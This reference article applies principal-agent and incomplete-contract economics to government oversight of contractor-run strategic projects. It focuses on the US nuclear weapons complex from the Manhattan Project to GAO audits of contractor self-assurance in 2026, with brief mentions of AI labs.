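# Formal and practical government control of strategic technology projects run by contractors

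## What control means, and what ownership adds to a contract

Governments have built much of their strategic technology through companies and universities, such as atomic bombs, ballistic missiles, fighter aircraft, spacecraft and, in the 2020s, advanced artificial intelligence. A technology is strategic when a government regards it as essential to defence or to the country's position against its rivals. Officials rarely have the engineers to build it themselves, so they have to decide what the state should own, what it should direct, and what it can leave to contractors.

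A state can own a project or direct it without doing both. The United States government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories, but companies and universities run them and employ the scientists. NASA held no shares in the companies that built the Apollo spacecraft, but its engineers closely directed the designs.

Formal control is the legal right to direct a project, whether that right comes from ownership, a statute or a contract. Practical control is the ability to get the important decisions made as the government wants, and to know whether they were carried out. Knowing matters as much as deciding, because a minister who gives an order but cannot find out whether it was carried out has formal control but perhaps no practical control.

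Economists draw a similar distinction. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior hires a subordinate to investigate several possible projects, of which at most one will go ahead. The two sometimes prefer different projects. Neither knows at the outset what any project would bring, but both can put effort into finding out. If the superior finds out, she picks the project that suits her best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves his proposal, because choosing without that knowledge could leave her with a far worse project. He then has real authority, although she could have overruled him.

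If the superior informs herself with probability p and the subordinate informs himself with probability q, she makes the choice with probability p, he makes it with probability (1 − p)q, and otherwise nothing happens. For example, if a ministry has time to study one decision in five and its contractor studies nine in ten, the ministry makes 20 per cent of the decisions and the contractor makes 72 per cent, even though the ministry keeps all its legal rights. How much value the ministry loses depends on how far the two sides' aims agree. If the contractor's favourite project is worth on average 90 per cent as much to the ministry as its own favourite, the ministry still gets about 85 per cent of the value it could have had. If the figure is 30 per cent, it gets about 42 per cent.

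In Aghion and Tirole's account, subordinates gain real authority when a superior has too many of them to oversee, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene (they mention oversight by more than one ministry). Large defence programmes tend to meet all three conditions. Close supervision, however, reduces a subordinate's initiative, because the subordinate gains less from investigating when the superior is more likely to be informed. If their aims differ enough, a subordinate may also pass on less information to a superior who holds formal authority, for fear of how she will use it, so a government that increases its legal control may learn less about the work.

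### The legal forms

Five legal arrangements recur in strategic projects. They are listed here from least to most state ownership, but more ownership does not necessarily mean more practical control.

Under an ordinary contract, the government buys a described product on agreed payment terms. The company owns its plant, chooses its methods and employs its staff. The government can inspect the product, accept or reject it, withhold payment and terminate the contract, as far as its terms and the law allow.

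A contract with close technical direction does not change ownership. Government engineers, or an organisation working for them, write detailed technical requirements, approve design changes and are stationed at the contractor's plant. Often the government or that organisation also acts as systems integrator, dividing the work among suppliers and making the parts work together.

A state with a minority shareholding has votes and perhaps a seat on the board, but other shareholders can outvote it. A golden share is a small or nominal holding that carries a veto over named decisions, such as the sale of the company. The state can use it to block a sale, but not to make the company start a research programme.

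In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement, the government owns the site and equipment, and a company or university operates the site and employs its staff.

Full nationalisation transfers ownership of the company or its assets to the government, which can then appoint the management and set the company's purposes. The people who know how the product works are usually still the existing staff, if they stay.

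Statutes can also give a government control without ownership. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give government orders priority and direct some industrial output. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) treats the seizure of a company as the extreme end of a range of controls over custody, access and release. It describes American policy towards AI developers in mid-2026 as "state access without formal state control". Writers on AI policy use the term "soft nationalisation" for the growth of such controls through contracts, rules, access and pressure.

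### Six tests of control

Because the legal form settles so little, comparing cases requires another measure. The list below was written for this reference and has no standing in law or economics. Each later case is assessed against it.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Authority | Who sets the goals, and can the government stop the work? |
| Information | Can the government see the work without relying on the contractor's account of it? |
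| Competence | Can the government's own staff judge what they see? |
| Custody | Who holds the product? |
| Replaceability | Could someone else do the job? |
| Usable sanctions | Does the government have penalties it can afford to impose? |

Formal control supplies most of authority and can supply custody, but it does much less for the other four. A law can entitle inspectors to enter a laboratory, but they may still not know whether the design they find there will work. Replaceability depends partly on whether another firm has the necessary skill and partly on technical data rights, which are the government's legal rights to use the designs, software and manuals that firm would need.

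The tests also depend on one another, so a score of five out of six can be misleading. The right to cancel a contract gives a government little control when cancelling would leave the air force without its only new fighter. Custody of a bomb means holding the physical object, while custody of an AI system means holding the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

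### Why a contract is not enough

The government's basic difficulty is what economists call a principal-agent problem. The government, as principal, depends on a contractor, its agent, that has its own aims and knows more about the work. The contractor may work less hard than it promised, or may have hidden its true ability before it was hired. Fixed prices, bonuses, audits and competition between bidders are all meant to bring the contractor's interests closer to the government's.

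All of this applies to public employees as well as private firms, since a civil servant in charge of a state arsenal is also an agent. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) start from this point in *The Proper Scope of Government* when arguing about when a government should provide a service itself and when it should contract the service out. They point out that if a politician could write a contract covering every eventuality, he could get the same result from a company as from public employees, and ownership would add nothing. Ownership matters because real contracts are incomplete. No one can foresee everything that will come up, and some of what the government wants is hard to describe in terms a court could enforce.

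Somebody has to decide the matters that a contract leaves out. Economists call the power to do so residual control rights. In the theory of incomplete contracts, which Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, owning an asset means having these rights over it. The owner of a factory decides how to use it in any situation that the contract does not cover.

Hart and colleagues take prisons as their main case, which shows that a long contract can still leave the important things open. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult institutions, 38 of them mandatory, on matters from bookkeeping to the calories in a meal. A 1990 contract between the Nashville government and the Corrections Corporation of America drew on those standards and also required three government employees to be on the premises permanently. But the standards on the use of force required little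 more than a written policy allowing it only as a last resort, for self-defence, to protect people and property, or to prevent escapes. They contained even less on the quality of guards. When the state of Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state played the gap down because the prisons may have kept their records differently, and three prisons are too few to prove much, but the gap was in an area that the contract had left vague.

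### A model of what ownership changes

The model that Hart and colleagues built has a government, a manager and a facility. The two sides sign a contract for a basic service at a fixed price. The manager can then put effort into two kinds of change that the contract does not cover and that do not breach it. Effort e on cutting cost saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on improving quality is worth β(i), after deducting what the improvement costs to provide. All of these are in money, and the effort itself costs the manager e + i. The best outcome for everyone together comes from the e and i that maximise

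c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

Suppose first that the manager owns the facility. He can cut cost without asking anyone, so he keeps the whole saving c(e), and the government suffers the damage b(e). For a quality improvement he has to go to the government, which is the only buyer and owes him nothing extra under the existing contract. The model has the two sides split any gain from bargaining equally. The private owner therefore maximises

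c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i.

The damage b(e) has dropped out of his calculation altogether.

If the government owns the facility, the manager is an employee and needs permission for either change. The government could also dismiss him and have a successor carry out his ideas, though it would lose a share λ of the gain, the share that depends on him personally. The two sides bargain over that share, and the employee gets half of it. He maximises

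(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

Now the damage counts, because the government considers it before approving a saving. But the employee receives only a fraction, λ/2, of what his ideas are worth. If the government could replace him at no loss (λ = 0), he has no reason to try anything new, and even if he is irreplaceable (λ = 1), he gets only half.

The private owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public manager does too little of both. Neither arrangement reaches the best outcome, and a numerical example can show how either could be the better choice.

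Let c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The private owner's last unit of effort on cost saves him 2/√e, and he stops at e = 4, where that saving equals the 1 it costs him. He gets half the gain from quality, so he chooses i = 1. He ignores the damage from cost cutting, so his choices are the same whatever its size, while the public manager's choices depend on it. The table shows a case of heavy damage, b(e) = 3√e, and one of light damage, b(e) = √e. Surplus is the total gain beyond the basic service.

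| Damage from cost cutting | Who owns the facility | e | i | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, b = 3√e | Private manager | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| | Government | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| | Best possible | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Light, b = √e | Private manager | 4 | 1 | 5.0 |
| | Government | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| | Best possible | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 |

(The original model assumes that damage grows at least in proportion to effort. The square roots depart from that to keep the arithmetic short. The solutions still hold, because the net saving c − b has diminishing returns.)

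In the heavy case, the private owner saves 8 in costs but destroys 6 in quality and spends 4 in effort, so society would have been better off had he left costs alone. The public manager barely cuts costs, and the quality this preserves is worth more than the improvements he fails to make. In the light case, the private owner still saves 8 but destroys only 2 in quality and adds 4 through improvements, so his service is cheaper and slightly better than the public one. With these functions, public ownership becomes the better choice when cost cutting destroys more than about 63 cents of quality for every dollar it saves.

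The share λ depends on how hard the government's manager is to replace. If λ rises to 1, the government cannot do without its manager, and the surplus under public ownership rises to 3.2 in the heavy case and 4.7 in the light case. A government that can easily replace its employees has more leverage over them but gets fewer ideas from them.

### Weapons, and the right to operate

Applying their model to defence, Hart and colleagues favour private companies for producing weapons because innovation is very important there and the government can limit damage to quality by writing performance requirements into the contract. That reasoning is stronger for a rifle than for a system whose requirements change while engineers are still designing it.

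They firmly favor public control of the armed forces and of nuclear weapons once built. A private company holding the stockpile could threaten to withhold it in an emergency and demand a huge payment. They concede that a general could attempt something similar and that coups do happen. But the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a company, and by then it might be too late. Much of the argument depends on who holds the weapons and how early the government can act, so a state may sensibly buy warhead components from private firms while refusing to let any firm hold the warheads.

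According to a footnote in the same paper, who has the right to use a prison may matter more than who owns it. If the government owns the building and sells a company the right to run it for some years, the company has the residual control rights for those years. On that reading, a GOCO contractor has roughly the control a private owner would have, except over decisions that the contract or a statute reserves to the government. Title to the land and the machines does not by itself give the government control over the other decisions. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, later applied the incomplete-contract approach to public-private partnerships, where a public service also depends on a private firm's decisions.

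### What the model leaves out

Both sides in the model can observe the effort, the savings and the harm to quality, but they cannot prove any of it to a court. A government that cannot judge the work is in a worse position. Public ownership had an advantage in the model because the manager needed approval before cutting costs in ways that could harm quality. That approval is a formality if the official cannot tell which cuts matter. He becomes the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model and approves what he receives. Leaving out this case is a large omission for advanced technology, and it is why information and competence are separate tests from authority.

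The model only partly represents a sole supplier. Once the contract is under way, there is no other facility and no other customer. But the two sides always split their gains equally, and the measure of success is the total surplus, whoever receives it. If a company extracts an extra billion from the government, the total surplus is unchanged, because the company is a billion richer. In principle, the government recovers such sums by paying a lower price at the start.

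Hart and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their example of a private company running American foreign policy. The government would keep changing what it wanted as the world changed, and each change would require a new negotiation in which the company had great bargaining power. No company could afford to pay up front for that much power, so the state does better to employ diplomats. Strategic technology is more like foreign policy than like a prison, because governments revise what they want from a missile or an AI system whenever a rival acts.

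Competition after the contract is signed is also missing. Where customers can judge quality and choose among suppliers, private firms that cut corners lose business, so the case for private firms is stronger. The effect is less clear when the government is the buyer, because a government with several suppliers can drop a bad one whether the suppliers are private or public. Being able to replace a supplier is therefore separate from private ownership, although advocates of privatisation often conflate the two.

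The basic model also assumes that the government acts for the public. In an extension that drops this assumption, bribery leads politicians to privatise too much, because a buyer will pay more for a business than a warden will pay for a job he could lose. Patronage pushes politicians against privatising, because they want to keep friends and unions on the public payroll.

A government may fail to enforce even what the contract does cover. In 1995 a riot broke out at a New Jersey detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the US Immigration and Naturalization Service. ESMOR had won the contract by underbidding a rival, partly on wages. It hired former warehouse guards, which the contract turned out to permit, but its training fell short of the contract's requirements. According to the Service's report, the company told its guards not to share information with government officers on site,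 and encouraged the Service to reassign an officer who had complained. The Service had authority, a written contract and staff in the building, but did not use its powers.

### Tasks that need loyalty more than low cost

The economist Oliver Williamson approached public ownership by asking why public bureaucracy is so common if everyone believes it to be inefficient. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), he answered that every form of organisation suits some kinds of work and suits others badly. He concentrated on what the political scientist James Q. Wilson had called sovereign transactions, with foreign affairs as the leading example. Williamson argued that the main hazard in such work is that staff will lack probity, meaning loyalty and honesty in carrying out the task. Foreign ministry staff who pursue their own policy, or slant their reports to suit a paymaster, endanger the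 state, which is a more serious problem than overspending on embassies.

Williamson therefore sees a purpose in the weak rewards of public employment, which are a drawback of public ownership in the prison model of Hart and colleagues. A diplomat with a secure career and no bonus for savings has less to gain by bending the job to his own advantage, and procedures that slow him down also make disloyalty harder. The difference reflects a distinction in Williamson's Nobel lecture. Agency theory and the economics of property rights, the family that includes the prison model, look mainly at setting the right incentives before the work begins. Williamson's own approach, transaction cost economics, is mainly about how the parties govern their relationship afterwards, when surprises come.

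The argument is clearly relevant to projects where a leak, a refusal or a private agenda would do more harm than a cost overrun. It is hard to test, because loyalty does not appear in financial accounts and an agency defending its budget can always claim that its work requires it. Dagdeviren and Robertson applied Williamson's wider theory to the choice between public and private water supply, and found very little support for it in either the sector's history or its present state. Water supply is very different from diplomacy, so their result counts more against the general theory than against the claim about sovereign tasks. *Governance as integrity* (2019) is closer to that claim. It uses a case study of internal oversight at the United Nations to criticise Williamson's 1999 framework, and considers independence alongside probity. The two can conflict, because an inspector who is thoroughly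 loyal to the organisation may be the wrong person to report that it is failing.

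## US nuclear weapons plants and laboratories since 1942

The United States has made its nuclear weapons under a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement since 1942, using what the Department of Energy (DOE) now calls management and operating contracts. DOE relies on these contracts for 90 per cent of its mission, according to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

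The effect of other factors on practical control is easier to see here than in most cases because the legal form has changed so little. During the Second World War, the Army generally got the decisions it wanted and found out fairly quickly when something went wrong. By 2012, federal officials at a plant that stored bomb-grade uranium believed they could not make the operator repair broken security equipment.

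### What the Army owned and what its contractors ran

The Manhattan Engineer District, a branch of the Army Corps of Engineers, ran the Manhattan Project and gave it its name. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942. By the end of the war, he and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion on factories and towns in three states and on university research, according to the Department of Energy's official history. The hardest task was making the explosive material. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which engineers could make only in a nuclear reactor.

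The Army bought about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for the uranium plants. At Hanford, in Washington State, the government took roughly 600 square miles under its war powers and notified some 1,500 residents afterwards, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. The government then brought in outside organisations to run the four main operations.

| Site | Work | Operator |
|---|---|---|
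| Y-12, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 with electromagnets | Tennessee Eastman |
| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion | Union Carbide |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | DuPont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | University of California |

Even Los Alamos, the most secret site, included its contractor's name in its title. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) calls it the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory of the University of California, working under a numbered government contract.

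### DuPont's terms

DuPont, a chemical company that had made explosives since 1802, did not want the plutonium job. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the company's engineers spent a week reviewing research at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists were developing the first reactor, and found no assurance that the process would work. They thought regular production might be possible in 1945 on the most favourable assumptions, but rated the odds as poor. Groves appealed to the company's patriotism, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, DuPont's president agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt.

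On 1 December 1942 Groves sent DuPont a letter of intent. Under the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract that later replaced it, the government paid all of DuPont's costs plus an agreed fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company one of the "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its directors feared another accusation of profiteering. The contract gave all patent rights to the government, which in return covered the company against any losses or liabilities.

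DuPont also insisted on complete control of the work. Groves welcomed this because it spared him from coordinating university scientists with an industrial company. The Chicago scientists, who had invented the process, took a subordinate role and at first resented it. The Army therefore gave a contractor very wide freedom on one of its most important tasks.

In the prison model of Hart and colleagues, a private operator cuts costs in ways that damage quality because he keeps the savings. DuPont's contract removed that danger because the company kept no savings. DuPont also had no patents on which to build a later business, and it had promised to leave the field after the war. The contract did little to reward saving money, but speed mattered much more. An arrangement like this depends on a contractor that wants the result for its own reasons, and a government can rarely count on finding one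 in peacetime.

### How Groves kept control

Groves could leave the design of the plants to companies because he kept firm control of the money, the goals and the schedule. Kenneth Nichols, who commanded the district from Tennessee, explained in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3* that the project held only enough money to meet its existing commitments and close everything down, and received the rest as the district needed it. The Army could therefore have stopped the work at any time without having to find money to pay off its contractors.

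Roosevelt's support guaranteed funding for the Manhattan Project and settled most disputes with other parts of the government. Because of secrecy, few people in Washington knew about the project, so it avoided the usual political bargaining over sites and contracts. Secrecy also meant that few people understood the project as a whole, and many employees learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

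Groves had sources of technical judgement besides the company doing the work. In November 1942 he sent a review committee to the laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley. Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired it, and the other three members came from DuPont, so the company was helping to assess a programme it was about to join. But other people checked the committee's conclusions. The committee doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium and recommended only a small plant. James Conant, a chemist and one of the government's chief scientific advisers, disagreed, and they compromised before the plan went to Roosevelt.

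Groves also set deadlines that contractors thought impossible. In January 1943 he told the Y-12 companies that the first "racetrack", an oval of magnets with 96 vacuum tanks, must be running by 1 July and that he wanted 500 tanks by the end of the year. The tank design was still changing. That July, Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. The physicist Ernest Lawrence, whose laboratory had developed the process, pressed for an improved design, but Groves decided to build the first four racetracks as planned.

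Groves was not always well informed. In November 1942 a government committee of scientists discovered that Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, was building the first experimental reactor at a university sports ground in the middle of the city. Compton had told neither the committee nor Groves. This was a serious lapse, but Groves immediately turned to scientists who could judge the risk for themselves. He and a group that included Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer spent several days checking the physics before they were satisfied that the danger was small.

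### The spare tubes at Hanford

The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944. After some hours its power faded, and later it restarted for no obvious reason.

A reactor runs because each splitting atom releases neutrons, which split other atoms. If something absorbs too many neutrons, the chain reaction stops. Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's link with the Chicago scientists, plotted the readings and saw that they followed the pattern of radioactive decay. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, the physicist John Wheeler suggested that radioactive iodine from the reaction was decaying into xenon, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The reaction died as xenon built up and revived as the xenon decayed. Enrico Fermi confirmed this by calculation and found that a more reactive core could overcome the effect.

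The reactor had room for more fuel because DuPont had built in extra tubes, which some scientists had objected to as excessively cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* attributes the decision to a DuPont engineer named Worthington, who followed normal practice in chemical engineering and added a third to the planned capacity. The finished reactor had about 2,000 tubes and needed about 1,950 of them to run steadily. Roger Rohrbacher, who worked at Hanford, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Fermi had thought 1,500 enough and that Greenewalt took the question to Groves. The story is second-hand, but it fits the one-third margin, since a third more than 1,500 is 2,000.

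DuPont's engineers included the extra tubes to allow for surprises in general, without predicting the xenon problem. The scientists who wanted fewer tubes also had a reasonable case, since extra construction took time in a race against Germany. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, DuPont had real authority over the reactor's design, and this did not hurt the Army because both wanted the same outcome. An official who judged every choice by its effect on the schedule might have removed the extra tubes and left the reactor unable to work.

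### DuPont leaves and the plant stays

In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another operator for Hanford. Groves called this "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and the Secretary of War appealed to the company's president, who politely refused. DuPont left in 1946 and General Electric took over. The government owned the reactors, the land and the patents, so it kept them when DuPont left, but it could not keep the company's engineers.

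In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had inherited the Army's plants, asked DuPont to return and build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, asked for full responsibility for design, construction and early operation, and for a letter from President Truman confirming the importance of the work. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont took a fee of one dollar, on the same terms as at Hanford. The company ran the site until 1989.

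### Least interference and Rocky Flats

In peacetime the Commission set production goals and mostly let its operators decide how to meet them, a practice that became known as "least interference". This had worked when Groves used it with DuPont, but he had combined it with short deadlines and constant technical review. The Commission's successors, including the Department of Energy, which took over the plants in 1977, continued to give operators this freedom but did not always maintain the technical review.

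Contractors operated Rocky Flats, near Denver, where they made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. *Contract AT(29-1)-1106*, an early operating agreement published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has separate articles on government inspection of records, property, safety and patents, so the Atomic Energy Commission had legal rights in these areas. A contract amendment, also on file at the CDC, set the operator's fee for the year from July 1952 at $330,000, which covered its profit and head-office costs. A fixed fee gives an operator no reason to inflate its costs, but it also does not reward the operator for looking for problems that the government has not noticed.

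On 6 June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant with a search warrant. The Department of Energy owned the plant, but the other agencies had needed a criminal search to find out what was happening there. In 1992 Rockwell International, which had run the plant since 1975, pleaded guilty to ten offences involving hazardous waste and water pollution and agreed to pay a fine of $18.5 million.

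Rockwell maintained that the Energy Department had known about its practices and had wanted production to continue. If so, the department knew more than it first appears, but had put output ahead of the law. Either way, the government bore most of the cost because it owned the site. It later spent about $7 billion cleaning it up, nearly 400 times the fine.

### The break-in at Y-12

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) took charge of the weapons sites. Congress had created it as a partly independent agency within the Energy Department after security failures at the laboratories. NNSA came to rely on "contractor assurance systems", in which the operator inspects its own work, records problems and plans repairs, while federal officials concentrate on whether the system as a whole works.

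Early on 28 July 2012 three peace protesters, Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli (Oak Ridge Today, 2012), cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium, the material for bombs. They painted slogans on the wall and beat it with a hammer.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), issued a month later, found that the alarms had worked but the guards had not responded properly. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside, and others heard the hammering but assumed it came from maintenance workers. A movable camera showed the intruders, but the guard operating it missed them. A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of order for about six months. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

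When the inspectors asked federal officials why they had let repairs pile up, the officials said they "could no longer intervene" since the contractor assurance system was introduced. They thought they had no power to press for a repair if the operator had recorded the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm rang. One official also had instructions to report only on whether contractors accomplished the mission, not on "how" they did their work.

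NNSA's local officials probably did have the power to give the contractor orders. According to officials at Y-12, within 24 hours of the break-in the site had reclassified its cameras as critical and started repairing all critical equipment. NNSA also sent B&W Y-12, the operator, a letter giving it 30 days to show why it should keep its contract. But the inspectors recommended that NNSA clarify its local office's authority, which suggests that the confusion was genuine. Officials who believe they lack the authority to give an order are unlikely to give it, so the practical effect on the contractor is the same as if they did lack it.

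Headquarters had little chance of noticing the problem because its information came from the contractors' assessments of themselves. The local federal office based its quarterly reports on self-assessments by the operator and the guard company, and NNSA based its ratings on the quarterly reports. Neither office checked the assessments properly, and headquarters rated Y-12 as one of its better sites.

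In its defence, NNSA said that another office of the department had assessed Y-12 in May 2012 and found a high probability of detecting intruders. The Inspector General accepted this but noted that the assessment covered only the alarms. Contractor and federal officials both received the information they needed in a daily list of defective equipment, but neither group analysed the defects' combined effect. More reporting would therefore not have solved the problem.

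The government was responsible for some of the faults. NNSA had put one company in charge of the cameras and alarms and another in charge of the guards, under separate contracts, so no contractor was responsible for security as a whole. It had dropped a planned barrier around the uranium building. In December 2011 it told the site to expect less money for security, and the guard company cut its patrols.

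Soon afterwards the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that one inspector found a copy of the next day's test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. According to Security Magazine, the Inspector General partly blamed NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" approach to its contractors. NNSA ended the division of responsibility by putting the guards under the site operator's contract. B&W Y-12 ran the site until 2014, when a new operator took over after a competition that had begun before the break-in.

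### Too much supervision of the wrong kind

Congress ordered a review of how the government ran the weapons complex. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had led Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. In March 2014, Augustine said of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), "The 'NNSA experiment' involving creation of a semiautonomous organization has failed" (Nextgov, *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says*, 2014). Mies called the agency's governance model "fundamentally flawed" (Schneider and Jacobson, *Governance Panel to Congress*, 2014).

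The final report came out that November. It concluded that many governance structures and practices were "inefficient and ineffective" and made 19 recommendations, according to the National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report*. The panel complained that officials spent too much effort on transactional oversight, which meant approving and checking many small decisions. It also complained that responsibility was so divided between NNSA and the rest of the Energy Department that nobody had clear authority over large decisions.

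Extensive checking can easily coexist with weak practical control. An official who cannot judge whether a warhead programme is sound can still check a travel claim, and he is less likely to be blamed for doing so. Several offices that can object, but none of which can decide, will also do a lot of checking. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts something like this when several superiors share the oversight.

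The laboratories have long complained that detailed supervision harms science. They say that reporting takes up researchers' time, that good scientists leave for places with more freedom, and that staff stop trying experiments that might fail. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2015), reviewing the panel's work for the department, listed similar concerns, including staff morale and direction from NNSA that encouraged risk avoidance and "excessive control". A sceptic might discount some of this as a contractor's view, because Lockheed Martin ran one of the weapons laboratories at the time, but Mies came from the customer's side, and Augustine (2016) told Congress that the panel's members had backed its findings unanimously.

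The laboratories' argument for judging results and leaving methods alone is strongest for research, where nobody can specify the result in advance, and the spare tubes at Hanford support it. The argument is much weaker for guarding uranium. Officials at Y-12 had followed this approach, and security looked excellent until it failed one night. An overseer has no results to measure before a rare disaster, so somebody has to inspect the methods.

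According to the National Academies, NNSA made a number of changes after the report. The Academies set up a panel in 2016, at Congress's direction, to track the progress of those changes.

### How many people watch the contractors

The Manhattan Project employed close to 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Only a few thousand were soldiers or civil servants, and many of those did technical work rather than supervision. By the spring of 1945, Y-12 alone needed almost 22,000 workers to operate (Department of Energy 2013).

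According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, NNSA had about 1,800 federal staff and more than 55,000 contractor employees in 2024, or about one official for every 30 contractor staff. The wartime ratio was probably not much better, so a shortage of federal staff cannot explain the whole loss of control since 1945, though it does make the present problem worse. An internal NNSA review in 2020 found that NNSA offices lacked the resources for effective technical oversight of contractors on two weapon modernisation programmes (Government Executive, 2024).

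Since then the government has lost more of the staff who oversee its contractors. NNSA lost over 130 employees early in 2025 to a programme that paid staff to resign, according to the Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. In April 2026 the agency's administrator said it planned to hire about 100 people (Salem 2026, *NNSA Williams*).

The losses were heavier at the Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up the waste from weapons production. It lost 409 people in the 2025 financial year, including 180 in jobs that the department considers critical, according to the GAO. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026), a news item on the audit, puts the office's vacancy rate at 45 per cent of the 1,515 staff it said in 2023 that it needed. The Spokesman-Review reported that federal staff at Hanford, where about 13,000 people work,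 fell from 305 to 209. The site went from one federal official for every 43 people working there to one for every 62.

### Self-assurance in 2026

Contractor assurance systems remained in use after the break-in. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (August 2026) examined three of them at clean-up projects. The federal offices at Hanford and Idaho had rated their contractors' systems effective, while the office at Los Alamos had not reached a conclusion. None of the three offices had defined "effective" or set criteria for it.

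The contractors' own records gave reason to doubt how well they tracked and corrected problems. At Hanford, an internal review sampled 33 problems from the two most serious categories and found that the contractor had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. At Idaho, 15 incidents in eight months put workers at risk of excessive radiation before the contractor recognised a trend. An official there said the system could be called a success for finding the pattern or a failure for needing 15 incidents to do it. Headquarters officials did not know about these incidents, although the local office said it had sent headquarters a quarterly report that included them.

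Headquarters is also supposed to assess how well its local offices supervise contractors. It had not followed a schedule for these assessments since 2020. Officials said they had prioritized helping local offices that were short of staff and expertise.

The three projects the GAO examined were not a representative sample, and none makes weapons. But the Energy Department's assessment office found in 2024 that contractors had mishandled a quarter of a representative sample of about 4,000 problems at nine sites. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements or suggestions, so the failures received attention late or not at all.

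Construction projects at the weapons sites have also run late and over budget. Between 2023 and June 2025, the total overrun on NNSA's major projects under construction rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion and their combined delay from 9 years to 30, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). Two buildings for processing uranium at Y-12 accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra cost. Common causes included poor project management by the operators, weak subcontractors and rising prices, so it would be unfair to blame the whole sum on poor oversight.

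The department has responded by giving contractors more authority. In March 2025 the Energy Secretary ordered changes that would let officials delegate the approval of projects costing up to $300 million and would limit independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion. The department's Office of Science has since given laboratory directors the power to approve major stages of 20 projects, and GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) points out that these directors are contractor employees. NNSA was preparing its own guidance on conducting fewer reviews.

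Officials expect faster and cheaper work. They may get it, because independent reviews take time and the old system had not prevented large overruns. The GAO warned that with fewer reviews, the department could have less confidence in its cost estimates and discover problems later. It also found that neither agency had set goals for judging the experiment, so they may not know whether it has worked.

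### The two periods by the six tests

| Test | 1942 to 1945 | Since about 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong. Groves set goals and deadlines and released money in stages. | Strong in law, but divided between offices and sometimes unused. |
| Information | Good, with lapses such as the Chicago reactor. | Weak. Officials have often relied on contractors' assessments of themselves. |
| Competence | Strong. Scientists outside the contractor could check its work. | Uneven, with shortages of technical staff. |
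| Custody | The government owned the sites and held the finished bombs. | Ownership is unchanged, but contractors guard the material. |
| Replaceability | Difficult. DuPont had no equal, though General Electric could run what it had built. | Moderate. The government can change the company at the top while most of the workforce stays. |
| Usable sanctions | Few, and rarely needed with a contractor that took no profit. | Fees, warnings and dismissal, often used only after a failure. |

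The wartime column makes the Army look somewhat better than it should. Groves had a single aim, a contractor that shared it and a president who backed him. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI usually have these years in mind, but a government cannot create such conditions by buying a laboratory. The Army also focused its control on getting a bomb quickly and gave much less thought to the waste. In 2026 the Energy Department estimated that cleaning up after decades of weapons production and nuclear research would cost another $641 billion to $840 billion and might continue until 2100.

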